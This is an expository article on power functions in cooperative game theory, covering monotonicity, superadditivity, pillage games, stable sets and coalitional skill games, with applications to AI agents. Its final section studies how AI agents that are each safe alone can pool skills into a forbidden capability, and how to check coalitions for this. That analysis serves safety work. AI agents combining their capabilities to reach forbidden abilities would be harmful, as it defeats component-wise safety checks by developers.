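# How to Value Coalitions of AI Agents: Power Functions and Their Monotonicity

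## Coalitions, power functions and monotonicity

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of agents can do when they act together. A coalition is a set of agents, such as people, firms, states, robots or computer programs, that can choose their actions together. A power function assigns each coalition a number for its strength. It lets us ask whether two weak agents together are stronger than one strong agent, or whether adding a member always makes a coalition stronger. The answers depend on the power function, and several quite different ones are reasonable.

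Monotonicity is the property that more is never worse. Only some sensible rules have it, even though it sounds obvious.

### From worth to power

In the standard model, which Airiau (2013) sets out in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, a characteristic function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), called its worth. The worth depends only on who is in S, not on what the members currently own or how the agents outside S are grouped. The coalition of all agents is called the grand coalition, and the empty coalition has worth 0. There are 2ⁿ coalitions of n agents, counting the empty one, so a full list of worths would have 1,024 numbers for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty, which is a good reason to want a formula instead.

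A characteristic function gives each coalition a worth that depends only on its members, which is too rigid for some conflicts. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) modelled a world in which any coalition can take resources from a less powerful one, at no cost and with certainty. Taking resources changes who owns what, which in turn changes who is powerful, so no characteristic function can describe the situation. Jordan's power function π(S, x) therefore depends on both the coalition S and the list x of what every agent holds.

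Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, use the division of a pie to compare three models of coalitions. With a characteristic function, any sufficiently large coalition can split the pie. With a partition function, which lets a coalition's value depend on how the other agents are grouped, a coalition must be larger than any other to do so. With a power function, the larger coalition wins, but if two are the same size, the richer one can win.

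Jordan's definition of a power function requires monotonicity, which *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) paraphrases as "more is better". Without this requirement, a power function is any rule that assigns a number to a coalition, possibly based on its members' holdings as well. We then have to find out whether more is better with the agents in question.

### Three things that go by the name of power

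A group's worth is what it can produce. People also use "power" to mean what a group can force on others or the share its members get.

Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, defines forcing precisely. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes X if its members have a joint strategy that brings the result into X whatever everyone else does. Power in this sense is the collection of things a coalition can bring about, regardless of what its members want. A coalition can have this power without producing any goods, as when a parliamentary majority forces through a law. A team of engineers may produce a great deal and still be unable to stop anyone from doing anything.

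Airiau splits the problem of coalitions into choosing the members and dividing the value they create. The value v(S) does not determine the division, so a coalition can have a high value and still leave one of its members with almost nothing.

The history of voting theory shows how easily people confuse influence with shares. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, distinguish I-power, a voter's influence over whether a bill passes, from P-power, the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect. Lionel Penrose measured I-power in 1946, while Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik based their 1954 index on P-power. Few people knew Penrose's paper, and for decades voting theorists either ignored influence or treated it as a quantity to divide among voters.

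A committee of three illustrates the difference. If two members vote yes or no at random, the third member's vote decides the outcome half the time under majority rule but only a quarter of the time under unanimity. The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 for each member under both rules, because the members are interchangeable and their shares must add up to one. Felsenthal and Machover also object that many decisions give the winners nothing to divide. A resolution of the UN Security Council, for example, helps or harms people well beyond those who voted for it.

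A voter's weight does not reliably indicate influence either. The lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games* include a vote with a quota of 51 and three voters with weights of 49, 49 and 2. Any two voters can win together and none can win alone, so the voter with weight 2 has exactly as much influence as each of the others. These measures all apply to single voters, but the same confusion can arise for groups. A coalition can have large resources but little ability to force an outcome, and give its members low payoffs.

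### One contest under three rules

Three agents, A, B and C, have strengths 5, 4 and 2, and they enter a contest that the stronger side wins. If A competes alone against B and C, the result depends on the rule for combining B's and C's strengths.

If strengths add, as they do when people pool money or pull on the same rope, B and C have 6 and beat A. If the stronger of the two acts for both, as when each side sends one player to a chess match, they have 4 and lose. If a random member acts, for instance because work goes to whichever member is free, their expected strength is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, which is less than B has alone.

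| How B and C combine | Strength of B and C | Strength of A | Winner | Effect of adding C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths add | 6 | 5 | B and C | +2 |
| The stronger member acts for both | 4 | 5 | A | 0 |
| A random member acts | 3 (expected) | 5 | A | −1 |

The agents are the same in every row, so the winner depends on the choice of function. Measuring the agents more accurately would not help much, because every verdict stays the same for any value of C's strength between 1.5 and 2.5. The strength C would need for B and C to win also varies a lot by rule. If strengths add, C needs only a little more than 1. If the stronger member acts, C needs more than 5, which would be enough to beat A without B. If a random member acts, C needs more than 6 for the pair's expected strength to exceed A's.

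The expected value in the last row averages over draws of different strengths. The difference doesn't affect who wins here, because A beats both B and C one against one. If A's strength had been 3.5, the average would still have favoured A, but the pair would have won whenever B was drawn.

### Four properties

Write S and T for coalitions, i for a single agent, and x and y for two lists of holdings.

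Coalition monotonicity is the condition that

if S ⊆ T, then π(S, x) ≤ π(T, x).

A power function is monotone if adding members never lowers a coalition's power. Two of the rules in the table are monotone. The random draw is not, since B has power 4 alone and 3 with C. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) uses "coalitional monotonicity" for a property of rules for dividing payoffs, which is unrelated to how strong a coalition is.

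Resource monotonicity is the condition that

if yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i in S, then π(S, y) ≥ π(S, x).

Resource monotonicity requires that giving members more resources never lowers their coalition's power. The strict version requires power to rise if every member gets strictly more. If strength itself counts as the resource, all three rules pass. Raising B from 4 to 5, for example, brings the pair's strength to 7, 5 and 3.5 respectively. The random draw is therefore monotonic in resources but not in membership. *A Ramsey bound on stable sets in Jordan pillage games* (2011) proves that Jordan's axioms are independent in general, meaning that none follows from the rest.

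Rowat and Kerber show that, under resource monotonicity, the power of S cannot depend on what outsiders hold. If two lists x and y agree on every member of S, each is at least as good for S as the other, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two powers are equal. When a rival outside S gets richer, the power of S stays the same, and the rival becomes harder to beat only because its own power rises.

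Superadditivity is a condition on coalitions that merge:

if S and T have no common member, then v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T).

Two such coalitions are worth at least as much merged as the sum of their separate values. The formula uses v, but it applies equally to a power function once the holdings are fixed. In the example, only the adding rule satisfies it, and the two sides are always equal. Airiau notes that theorists call such games inessential, since nobody gains anything by cooperating. The rule that the stronger member acts for both fails, because B and C have 4 + 2 = 6 apart but 4 together.

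Responsiveness is the condition that

if i is not in S and π({i}, x) > 0, then π(S ∪ {i}, x) > π(S, x).

Under one monotonicity condition, adding a member who has some power alone strictly raises the coalition's power. The condition fails when B, the stronger member, acts for both, because C has a strength of 2 alone but adds nothing to B. Rowat and Kerber find the condition technically useful but concede that it excludes plausible cases, such as the champion function, under which a coalition is as strong as its strongest member.

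### How superadditivity and monotonicity are related

Textbooks tend to define superadditive and monotone games one after the other and leave it at that. Caulier (2009), in *A note on the monotonicity and superadditivity of TU cooperative games*, complains that some authors have as a result assumed both when one would have done. The link he proves is short. Suppose v is superadditive and no coalition has a negative worth. Let S be part of a larger coalition T, and let R be the members of T who are not in S. S and R have no common member, so

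v(T) ≥ v(S) + v(R) ≥ v(S).

The first step is superadditivity, and the second holds because v(R) is not negative. Together they give coalition monotonicity. The same reasoning gives responsiveness, because a newcomer whose worth alone is positive raises the coalition's worth by at least that much.

The proof fails without the condition on negative values, as Caulier's sewer example shows. Three neighbours each get a subsidy of 4 towards connecting to the network. Connecting alone costs A 1, and B and C 5 each. Any pair can connect for 6, and all three together for 7. Subsidies minus costs give A a worth of 3, B and C a worth of −1 each, every pair a worth of 2 and the whole group a worth of 5. The game is superadditive because merging separate coalitions never lowers their total worth. But it is not monotonic, because A alone is worth 3 and A with B is worth 2. Adding B lowers the worth by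 1 because A and B pay 6 in total whether they connect together or separately, so no saving offsets B's worth of −1.

The converse fails even when every value is positive. In Caulier's counterexample, each of three agents is worth 1 alone, each pair is worth 1.5, and all three together are worth 2.4. Adding an agent always increases a coalition's value, so the game is monotone. It is also responsive. But one agent and a separate pair are worth 2.5 in total, more than the 2.4 they are worth merged. A person who owned all three agents and wanted the largest total value would keep them all separate, for a total of 3.

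Adding agents one by one is also a different test from merging teams. Caulier gives an example with four agents worth 0.1 each, where every pair is worth 1, every trio 1.2 and the full group 1.5. Adding an agent to any group raises the group's value by at least the 0.1 that agent is worth alone. But merging two pairs lowers their combined value from 2 to 1.5. Someone who tested only single additions would conclude that bigger groups are better and miss the loss from merging pairs.

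Superadditivity also depends more on the scale of the values than the other properties do, because it adds them. Adding makes sense for money or finished tasks, but it is doubtful for a measure of strength that only ranks sides in a contest, since any order-preserving transformation leaves the winners unchanged. Squaring the values in the three-agent counterexample gives 1, 2.25 and 5.76, which keeps the ranking but makes the game superadditive. Coalition monotonicity survives any order-preserving transformation, so it is the safer property to test when the scale is arbitrary.

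### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a program in which a model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers have long studied coalitions of software, and Airiau's survey covers task allocation and electronic marketplaces. Three features of today's agents make the choice of power function more pressing for them than for a committee or an alliance.

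Operators can copy AI agents. A human coalition has to find and recruit another B, whereas a software coalition needs only the computing power to run one. If strengths add, a second copy of B raises the side's strength from 4 to 8, well above A's. If one copy acts for all, even one chosen at random, a thousand copies of B still have a strength of 4 and lose to A. So the outcome depends almost entirely on how power grows with the number of members, and the rules differ on this.

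Agents can also share tools and memory. The list x assigns each holding to one agent, which works for coins but not for shared holdings. If B and C both read the same database, a rule that adds up what each can use will count the database twice. B may also lose nothing if C leaves.

Finally, a developer can put many agents under one coordinating agent that hands out the work and decides whose output to use. How B and C combine then depends on the coordinator. A coordinator that always picks B gives them a strength of 4, and one that cannot tell B from C gives them an expected strength of 3. To reach 6, it would have to divide the job so that both contributions count in full, which is not possible for every job.

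## Adding up what members hold

The simplest way to measure a coalition's power is to add up what its members own, so members who lose what they own also lose power. Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, point to great powers that send military aid to client states, and to Google, which sold patents to the phone maker HTC. Within days, HTC used them to sue Apple. Such resources are valuable in themselves and also make their holder harder to beat.

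Jordan's pillage games model contests over such resources in a world without courts or police. The sum of members' holdings is the leading example of a power function in these games, and most known results concern that sum or closely related functions.

### How one division replaces another

The agents share one unit of a resource. A division x lists what each agent holds, and the holdings add up to one. To find out whether a new division y can replace x, sort the agents into those who would gain, W, and those who would lose, L. Then y dominates x if

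π(W, x) > π(L, x).

Both sides fight with the power they have under the old division, so what attackers would gain by winning does not add to their power. A tie leaves the old division in place. Agents whose holdings would stay the same take no side. Rowat and Kerber contrast this neutrality with the original theory of partition functions, which assumed that everyone outside a coalition opposes it.

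Suppose A, B and C hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' holdings. A and B can take everything C has, because 0.8 is more than 0.2. A can also take everything B has alone, since C stands aside and 0.5 is more than 0.3. B and C cannot take A's holdings, because together they only match A's 0.5.

Jordan requires three things of a power function, all of them forms of monotonicity. Rowat and Kerber label them WC, WR and SR.

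WC is coalition monotonicity, so adding members must not hurt. It excludes the random draw from the earlier contest.

WR, or resource monotonicity, requires that extra holdings never reduce a coalition's power. It excludes possessions that are a burden, such as a baggage train that slows an army.

SR is the strict version, which requires power to rise if every member gets strictly more. Pure headcount satisfies WC and WR but fails SR, because a coalition of three has power 3 whether its members are rich or poor. A rule that counts holdings only above some threshold also fails SR.

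### Three ways to weigh headcount against resources

Jordan studied three power functions in detail. In Rowat and Kerber's notation, with sums over the members of C and |C| for their number, they are:

- Wealth is power: π(C, x) = Σ xᵢ
- Strength in numbers: π(C, x) = Σ (xᵢ + v), where v ≥ 0
- Cobb–Douglas: π(C, x) = |C|^α · (Σ xᵢ)^(1−α), where 0 < α < 1

Under "wealth is power", headcount does not itself add to a coalition's power. "Strength in numbers" gives each agent an intrinsic strength v that nobody can take away. Cobb–Douglas, a formula economists use to combine labour and capital, multiplies headcount and resources.

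Let one agent hold 0.6 and two others 0.2 each, and let the rich agent face the pair.

| Power function | Agent with 0.6 | Pair with 0.2 each | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth is power | 0.60 | 0.40 | Rich agent |
| Strength in numbers, v = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Rich agent |
| Strength in numbers, v = 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Pair |
| Cobb–Douglas, α = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | Rich agent |
| Cobb–Douglas, α = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | Pair |

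The pair overtakes the rich agent once v passes 0.2 under strength in numbers, or once α passes about 0.37 under Cobb–Douglas. The two functions can therefore agree on this contest, but they disagree about agents who own nothing. Ten penniless agents have power 10v under strength in numbers, but any number of them have zero power under Cobb–Douglas because their headcount multiplies zero.

The value of a recruit with no resources also differs. Under strength in numbers, it is always v units of resources. Under Cobb–Douglas with α = 0.5, adding the recruit is equivalent to doubling a lone agent's resources, but to increasing the resources of a group of ten by only 10%.

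Cobb–Douglas is superadditive. All three agents together have power 1.73, while the rich agent and the pair have a total of 1.67 when apart. Superadditivity matters little here, because a pillage game uses power only to rank the two sides.

### Core and stable set

The core is the set of divisions that no other division dominates. Jordan showed, and Rowat and Kerber restate, that a division is in the core exactly when every agent who holds anything is at least as powerful as all the others combined. If some holder is weaker than the others combined, they can rob that agent and share the proceeds. If no holder is, no pillage can succeed, because the victims include at least one holder and, by WC, the robbers are no stronger than all the agents other than that holder combined.

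That is a demanding test, and sometimes no division passes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a more permissive idea. A set of divisions is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no division in the set dominates another one in the set.
- External stability: for every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

Any stable set contains the whole core. It may also contain divisions that are dominated by divisions outside the set, but foresight can keep agents from acting on this. Jordan proved that a set is stable exactly when it is the core for agents who share consistent expectations about which pillage would follow each pillage. An agent who expects that joining a robbery today will lead to being robbed tomorrow may refuse to take part.

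### Three agents of equal strength

Here a coalition's power is its members' total holdings plus their total intrinsic strength. In the first case, three agents each have intrinsic strength 0. An agent who holds everything has power 1 against 0, so the other two cannot dislodge it. An equal split between two agents is also stable, because each of them has power 1/2 and the other two agents together have 1/2. The core therefore contains six divisions, three of each kind.

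The stable set has nine divisions. It adds (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the two versions in which B or C has the half. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), A is stronger than B and could rob B if C stood aside, so this division is not in the core. But every pillage that can succeed from here leaves A with more than half, and A can then take the rest. If C expects this, it defends B, and together they have exactly enough power to stop A. B has the same reason not to join A against C.

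If each agent has intrinsic strength 2, the sole owner has power 3 and the other two together have 4, so they overthrow it. The core is empty because any single agent has power of at most 3 and any two together have at least 4. The only stable set consists of the three equal splits between two agents: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

Internal stability holds because at (1/2, 1/2, 0), C has power 2 and can't take B's half, since B has power 2.5. External stability holds because at any division outside the set, two agents hold less than 1/2 each. Their combined power is at least 4, the third agent's is at most 3, and both gain by moving to an equal split between themselves.

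B and C could still rob A at (1/2, 1/2, 0), for example by moving to (0, 3/4, 1/4). But then A and C, who each hold less than half, would take everything from B, so a farsighted B stays with A. Some pair therefore shares the resource and one agent gets nothing, but the theory doesn't determine which agent that will be.

The cases between 0 and 2 are less tidy than one would expect.

| Intrinsic strength of each agent | Core | Stable set |
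|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sole ownership; equal splits between two | Those six divisions plus (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and its reorderings |
| Between 0 and 1 | Sole ownership | None |
| Exactly 1 | Sole ownership | Sole ownership; equal splits between two |
| Above 1 | Empty | Equal splits between two |

To see why no stable set exists in the second row, suppose each agent has intrinsic strength 0.5. At (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), A has power 1.25, and so do B and C together. A division in a stable set that dominates this one can't give A more, because A could then take everything, and sole ownership is already in the set. It can't give A less, because no coalition is strong enough to beat A. So it must leave A's share at 0.75 and give B some of C's. But whatever B takes, B could take more, and each new division dominates the one before, until they reach (0.75, 0.25, 0). A stable set would have to include this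 last division, but it can't, because C has nothing to lose and so no reason to help B, and A can take B's share with power 1.25 against 0.75. Cobb–Douglas power has no stable set either.

The problem comes partly from adding holdings linearly. Rowat and Kerber replace each agent's holdings with their square root, so that extra resources add less and less power. For every common strength between 0 and 1, this game has a unique stable set. With strength 0.5, the set includes a division of roughly (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The same total holding now produces more power when it is spread out than when it is concentrated, so B and C defend themselves best when they hold equal amounts, and A gains by moving towards equality between them. The chain therefore runs to the middle, where it can stop, instead of to the edge as it did under the linear sum.

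More agents make sole ownership harder to defend. With n agents of equal intrinsic strength v, the owner has 1 + v and the others together have (n − 1)v, so the owner survives only if v is at most 1/(n − 2). This limit is 1 for three agents and 0.1 for twelve.

When v is above 1, one extra member adds more power to a coalition than the entire resource does. The larger coalition therefore always wins, and holdings matter only between coalitions of equal size. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) proves that for any odd number of agents, exactly one stable set treats all agents alike. In that set, a bare majority shares the resource equally. With five agents, any three hold a third each and the other two hold nothing.

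### When strengths differ

Real agents rarely have the same intrinsic strength, so a theory that covers only identical agents is hard to test on data. Kerber and colleagues therefore gave each agent i its own strength vᵢ, in what they call asymmetric majority pillage games, and solved the three-agent case completely.

An agent can defend sole ownership exactly when its strength is at least the sum of the others' strengths minus 1. A division between two agents is in the core only if every other agent has strength zero, the two have equal total power, and their strengths differ by less than 1. No division in which three agents hold something is in the core. For three agents, this leaves eight possible cores, one of which is empty.

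When the core is empty, the only candidate for a stable set is again the three equal splits, even though the agents are no longer equal. These splits form a stable set if and only if the strongest and weakest agents differ by at most 1/2 in intrinsic strength. With strengths 2.4, 2 and 2, the strong agent has a power of 2.4 when it owns nothing, which is not enough to rob a weak agent that has half the resource and a power of 2.5. With strengths 2.6, 2 and 2, it can rob that agent, and no stable set exists. The stable set therefore stays the same as the gap in strength grows to 1/2, rather than gradually giving the strong agent a larger share.

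If the core is not empty, the existence of a stable set is even less assured. Kerber and colleagues find that no stable set exists for large ranges of strengths, so the theory makes no prediction there. Their most informative results come from the case in which only A has any intrinsic strength.

| A's intrinsic strength (B and C have none) | Number of stable divisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| Above 0 and below 1/3 | No stable set |
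| At least 1/3 and below 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| Above 1 | 1 (A owns everything) |

At strength 1/2, the six divisions are sole ownership by A, B or C, plus (0.25, 0.75, 0), (0.25, 0, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). A holds a quarter in every division it shares. With no intrinsic strength, it would hold half in three of the five divisions it shares and a quarter in the other two. Strength lowers A's share because A needs fewer resources to balance the others. It helps A only once A can take everything. An agent can therefore be stronger than each of its rivals and still hold the least, as A does in (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

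### How many stable divisions there can be

A prediction of nine divisions is still fairly precise, given that there are infinitely many ways to divide the resource. Rowat and Kerber proved that this precision is typical of three-agent power functions that satisfy Jordan's axioms and three further conditions. Any such function has at most one stable set, which contains at most 15 divisions. The three conditions are anonymity, continuity and responsiveness. Anonymity means that power depends on the members' holdings and number but not on who they are. Continuity means that power does not jump when holdings change slightly. Responsiveness, defined earlier, excludes the champion function.

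At most 15 divisions can be stable. Three are those in which one agent owns everything. Up to nine more lie on three curves, with up to three on each. Each agent has one curve, made up of the divisions at which it exactly matches the other two. The last three are either the equal splits between two agents or three divisions that replace them. Rowat and Kerber also found a power function that reaches 15, so nobody can lower the limit without adding conditions.

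The limits are looser without anonymity, continuity and responsiveness. *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (Saxton, 2011) uses only Jordan's three axioms to show that a three-agent stable set has at most 27 divisions. For n agents, the number is below 3^(2ⁿ − 1), a bound that exceeds 14 million for four agents. Saxton constructed very large sets that meet the internal condition but could not determine whether they extend to full stable sets, so the true maximum may be far lower.

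Uniqueness also fails without anonymity. Mackenzie and colleagues constructed a game with one strong agent, whose intrinsic strength is 10, and three weak ones. The strong agent can take everything at nearly every division of the resource. The exceptions are four divisions in which the weak agents hold the whole resource and have an intrinsic strength of 3 each if all three act together. The resource adds 1 to their power, so their total is 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, which equals the strong agent's.

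The weak agents can still take from one another. At each of the four special divisions, two of them can overpower the third and move to another special division. These moves form a cycle: a replaces d, d replaces b, b replaces c, and c replaces a. Divisions a and b do not dominate each other, nor do c and d. Sole ownership by the strong agent therefore forms one stable set with a and b, and another with c and d, and the game's description gives no reason to prefer either. With more groups of three weak agents, a game with n agents can have 2 to the power (n − 1)/3 stable sets, or 1,024 for 31 agents.

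The power function here jumps at four isolated points, but the result does not depend on those jumps, since Mackenzie and colleagues also give a continuous version. All their games satisfy WC, WR and SR, so monotonicity does not guarantee a unique prediction. It is still unknown whether anonymity would be enough for larger groups.

With more than one resource, two divisions can dominate each other even when there are only two agents. In another example from the paper, the second good counts two and a half times as much towards power as the first. Under one division, agent 1 holds 95% of the first good and 28% of the second, and agent 2 has the rest. The other division swaps these bundles. Both agents prefer the bundle with 95% of the first good, but the other bundle makes its holder stronger. The agent with the preferred bundle therefore loses it to the other agent, so each division dominates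 the other. This can't happen with a single resource, because having more of it makes an agent both better off and stronger.

### What depends on monotonicity

Stable sets are finite because of SR. Jordan's argument, as Saxton presents it, starts with four divisions in a stable set, ordered so that the same agents W gain at every step and the same agents L lose. At the second division, W cannot be stronger than L, or it would force the move to the third. L cannot be stronger than W either, or it would force a return to the first. So W and L have equal power at the second division, and by the same reasoning at the third. But every member of W is richer at the third division than at the second, and every member of L is poorer, so by SR W has become stronger and L weaker. They therefore cannot have equal power at both divisions. This means that no stable set contains four such divisions, whereas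 any infinite set of divisions would have to contain them.

The classic majority game does not satisfy SR, because a larger coalition always wins, whatever its members hold. With three agents, the game has infinitely many stable sets, most of them infinite. For example, one agent's share may stay fixed while the other two divide the rest in every possible way, because neither can overpower the other. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that letting wealth break ties eliminates the infinite sets and leaves only the three equal splits.

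WC is more useful in practice because it shortens the core test. To check whether a sole owner is safe, one only has to compare it with all the other agents together, since no smaller coalition of them is stronger. This shortcut can fail without WC, for example when a coalition's power is the average of its members' individual powers. Suppose A owns everything and has intrinsic strength 0, B has intrinsic strength 1.5 and C has 0. A has power 1, which is more than the 0.75 that B and C have together, but B alone has 1.5 and can rob A. Checking whether A is secure then requires checking every group of its rivals, which means 511 groups if there are ten agents in total.

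Under WR, a coalition's power doesn't depend on outsiders' holdings. This makes the arithmetic easy but excludes some real cases. For example, if C's wealth consists of fortifications that make it harder for A and B to operate together, the power of the coalition of A and B falls as C gets richer. No function that satisfies WR can represent this.

### Seizure without cost, power without secrets

In a pillage game, the stronger side takes what it wants without losing anything. This is a poor description of violence, but Rowat and Kerber defend it as a description of contests that never turn violent. For example, merchant ships surrender to pirates, junior staff put up with abusive seniors, and opponents of a newly elected government pay their taxes. In each case everyone knows who would win, so nobody fights. Rowat and Kerber suggest that the word "pillage" is misleading because it brings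 to mind encounters between strangers.

Under this defence, seizure uses up no resources only if power is common knowledge, which is a strong assumption. Agents need to know who is stronger now and who would be stronger after each possible redistribution, since otherwise they cannot foresee who will be robbed next. If they disagree, they may fight, which uses up resources, and either side could win.

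A small error would overturn some of the results. With no intrinsic strength, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is stable because B and C together have exactly as much power as A. If A has an intrinsic strength of 0.01, it wins by 0.51 to 0.50, and by Kerber and colleagues' results, the whole stable set disappears. The equal splits with intrinsic strength 2 are much less sensitive to error, because C falls short of B by 0.5 and any pair beats the remaining agent by at least 1. The model is therefore more trustworthy where headcount dominates than where wealth does, although "wealth is power" is the simpler formula.

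The assumption that seizure is costless also matters for the cases where no stable set exists. The argument at (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) requires B to keep taking from C however little C has left. If every seizure had a small fixed cost, B would stop before C had nothing, and C would still have a reason to help B against A. The proof would then fail, so the lack of stable sets may be due more to the assumption than to how real balances of power work.

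Jordan's original model also fixes the total at one unit, so a transfer cannot increase it. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, Jordan adds production, so redistributing land may raise total output by enough to compensate the original owners. But once they have given up the land, they may no longer have the power to make anyone compensate them. Expecting this, they use the power they still have to block the transfer, and the extra output is lost.

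## Combining skills that no member has alone

A sum treats contributions as interchangeable, so three agents who hold 0.1 each can replace one who holds 0.3. Skills often aren't interchangeable. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2010), in *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games*, give the example of rescuing a person trapped in a burning room. The rescue takes the combined skills of a firefighter, a medic and a stretcher-carrier, so three firefighters would not be enough.

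Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008), in *Coalitional Skill Games*, built a power function for such cases. Each agent i has a set of skills K(i), and each task t needs a set of skills K(t). A coalition S can do a task if its members jointly have every skill the task needs:

- Pooled skills: K(S) is the union of K(i) over all members i of S
- Doable tasks: D(S) is the set of tasks t with K(t) ⊆ K(S)
- Value: v(S) = u(D(S))

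The function u gives a value to each set of tasks. In the simplest version, every task has a weight, and u adds the weights of the tasks the coalition can do.

Suppose A can search, B can code, and C can code and test. Task 1 needs search and coding, task 2 needs coding and testing, and task 3 needs all three skills. Each task is worth 1.

| Coalition | Pooled skills | Doable tasks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
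| A | Search | None | 0 |
| B | Coding | None | 0 |
| C | Coding, testing | 2 | 1 |
| A and B | Search, coding | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | Search, coding, testing | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| B and C | Coding, testing | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | Search, coding, testing | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

A and B are worth nothing alone but can do task 1 together. Adding up individual strengths cannot reproduce this table. The first three rows give A, B and C strengths of 0, 0 and 1, so A and C together would be worth 1 instead of 3.

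### Complementary and duplicated skills

What an agent adds depends on which skills the others already have. C is worth 1 alone but adds 3 when it joins A, because search, coding and testing complement one another. B adds 1 when it joins A but nothing when it joins C, which can already code. The same function therefore gives increasing returns for some additions and no returns for others.

Copies are the extreme case of overlapping skills. If strengths added, two copies of C would be worth 2. In the skill game, any number of copies is worth 1, because the extra copies bring no new skill. Replacing one copy with A would raise the value to 3. A second copy of C has power alone but adds none to the first, so the game is not responsive.

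Adding up strengths is a special case of a skill game. If each agent has a skill that nobody else has, and each skill has its own task worth that agent's strength, a coalition's value is the sum of its members' strengths. Bachrach and Rosenschein use this construction, with a threshold for winning, to represent weighted voting. How much a second copy of a program adds therefore depends on how the modeller labels its skills. It adds nothing if both copies have the single skill "coding", but adds its full strength if each copy has a private skill with its own task.

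A second copy of an AI agent adds no new skills, but it can work at the same time as the first. The basic model ignores this benefit because it assumes that skills are never used up, so a single agent could do a hundred tasks as easily as one. *It's Not Whom You Know* (2019) considers tasks that can require the same skill more than once. If a task needs two coders, a second copy of a coding agent adds value, but a third does not.

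Bachrach and colleagues instead deal with limited capacity by letting the agents split into teams that work separately. Each team gets credit for every task it can do. Two copies of C earn 2 as separate teams but only 1 as a merged team, so skill games are not always superadditive.

How the agents are split into teams may also matter. Suppose a single task needs skills a, b, c and d, and four agents have the pairs ab, bc, cd and da. Working as one team, they can do the task once. If ab teams up with cd, and bc with da, each team has all four skills, so the task gets done twice. But if ab teams up with bc, that team lacks d and the other team lacks b, so neither can do it. Bachrach and colleagues prove that even with one task, deciding whether any split earns more than 1 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. The problem becomes easy if no more than two agents have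 each skill, as in this example.

### Why an extra member cannot hurt

Bachrach and Rosenschein prove that their function is monotone in three steps. If S is part of a larger coalition T, then T has every skill that S has. It can therefore do every task that S can do. And a larger set of doable tasks is worth at least as much as a smaller one, so

v(S) = u(D(S)) ≤ u(D(T)) = v(T).

The first two steps follow from the definitions, but the third is an assumption that holds if a coalition is free to leave unwanted tasks undone.

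As with pillage games, monotonicity saves work. To find out whether any coalition can earn something without a particular agent, it is enough to evaluate the coalition of all the other agents, because if that coalition earns nothing, none of its subsets can.

Caulier's sewer game, in which adding B to A lowers the value from 3 to 2, shows what can happen without the assumption. It can be written as a skill game in which each agent has one private skill. A's skill completes a task worth 3, B's and C's skills each complete a task worth −1, and B's and C's skills together complete another task worth 4. These four tasks reproduce every value in the game. B weakens A's coalition because B brings a task worth −1 that the coalition cannot decline.

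Bachrach and colleagues prove that the same construction can represent any characteristic function, so the skill model is monotone only because of the restriction on u. In the worst case, the construction needs one task for every coalition, so it is practical only when most of the weights are zero.

Negative tasks are also an awkward way to represent the drawbacks of working together. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) instead subtracts delay, risk and duplicated work from the quality of the result, and does not assume that a larger coalition is better.

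### When skills produce further skills

In the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, DeepMind research scientist Bullard proposes using skill games to describe what AI agents can do collectively, and suggests weighing the tasks they complete against a safety penalty. Pooling skills can be dangerous because the group may gain an ability that nobody wanted it to have. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with rules for how capabilities combine into new ones.

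A rule lists some capabilities and what they produce when all of them are present. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the set can reach by applying each rule whose conditions it meets, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. In Spera's example of a travel agent, the program starts out able only to interpret a request and look up the customer's profile. After five rounds it has twelve capabilities, including flight booking and a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

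Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them. A minimal unsafe set is one that is unsafe but becomes safe if it loses any one of its members. Spera's criterion for a coalition S is that

S is unsafe if and only if M ⊆ K(S) for some minimal unsafe set M.

Here is a small case with capabilities p, q, r, s and f, of which only f is forbidden. There are two rules:

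- p and q together produce r
- r and s together produce f

Agent A has p and s, and agent B has q. Neither rule applies to either agent alone, so each is safe on its own. Together they have p, q and s, so the first rule gives them r, the second then gives them f, and the pair is unsafe. The minimal unsafe sets are {f}, {r, s} and {p, q, s}, and the pair's pool contains the last one. If B had p instead of q, the pool would contain no minimal unsafe set and the pair would be safe.

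A group can gain a capability that no member could reach alone only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every capability followed from a single other one, a group could reach only what some member could already reach alone, and safe agents would stay safe together. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known that combinations can do what their parts cannot. Spera's contribution is to apply this to AI agents, whose developers often check components one at a time.

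Checking every pair isn't enough either. If one agent has p, another has q and a third has s, each pair is safe but the three together are not. If the largest minimal unsafe set has k capabilities, it is enough to check every coalition of up to k agents. This is because every unsafe pool contains a minimal unsafe set, and at most k of the agents are needed to supply that set's capabilities.

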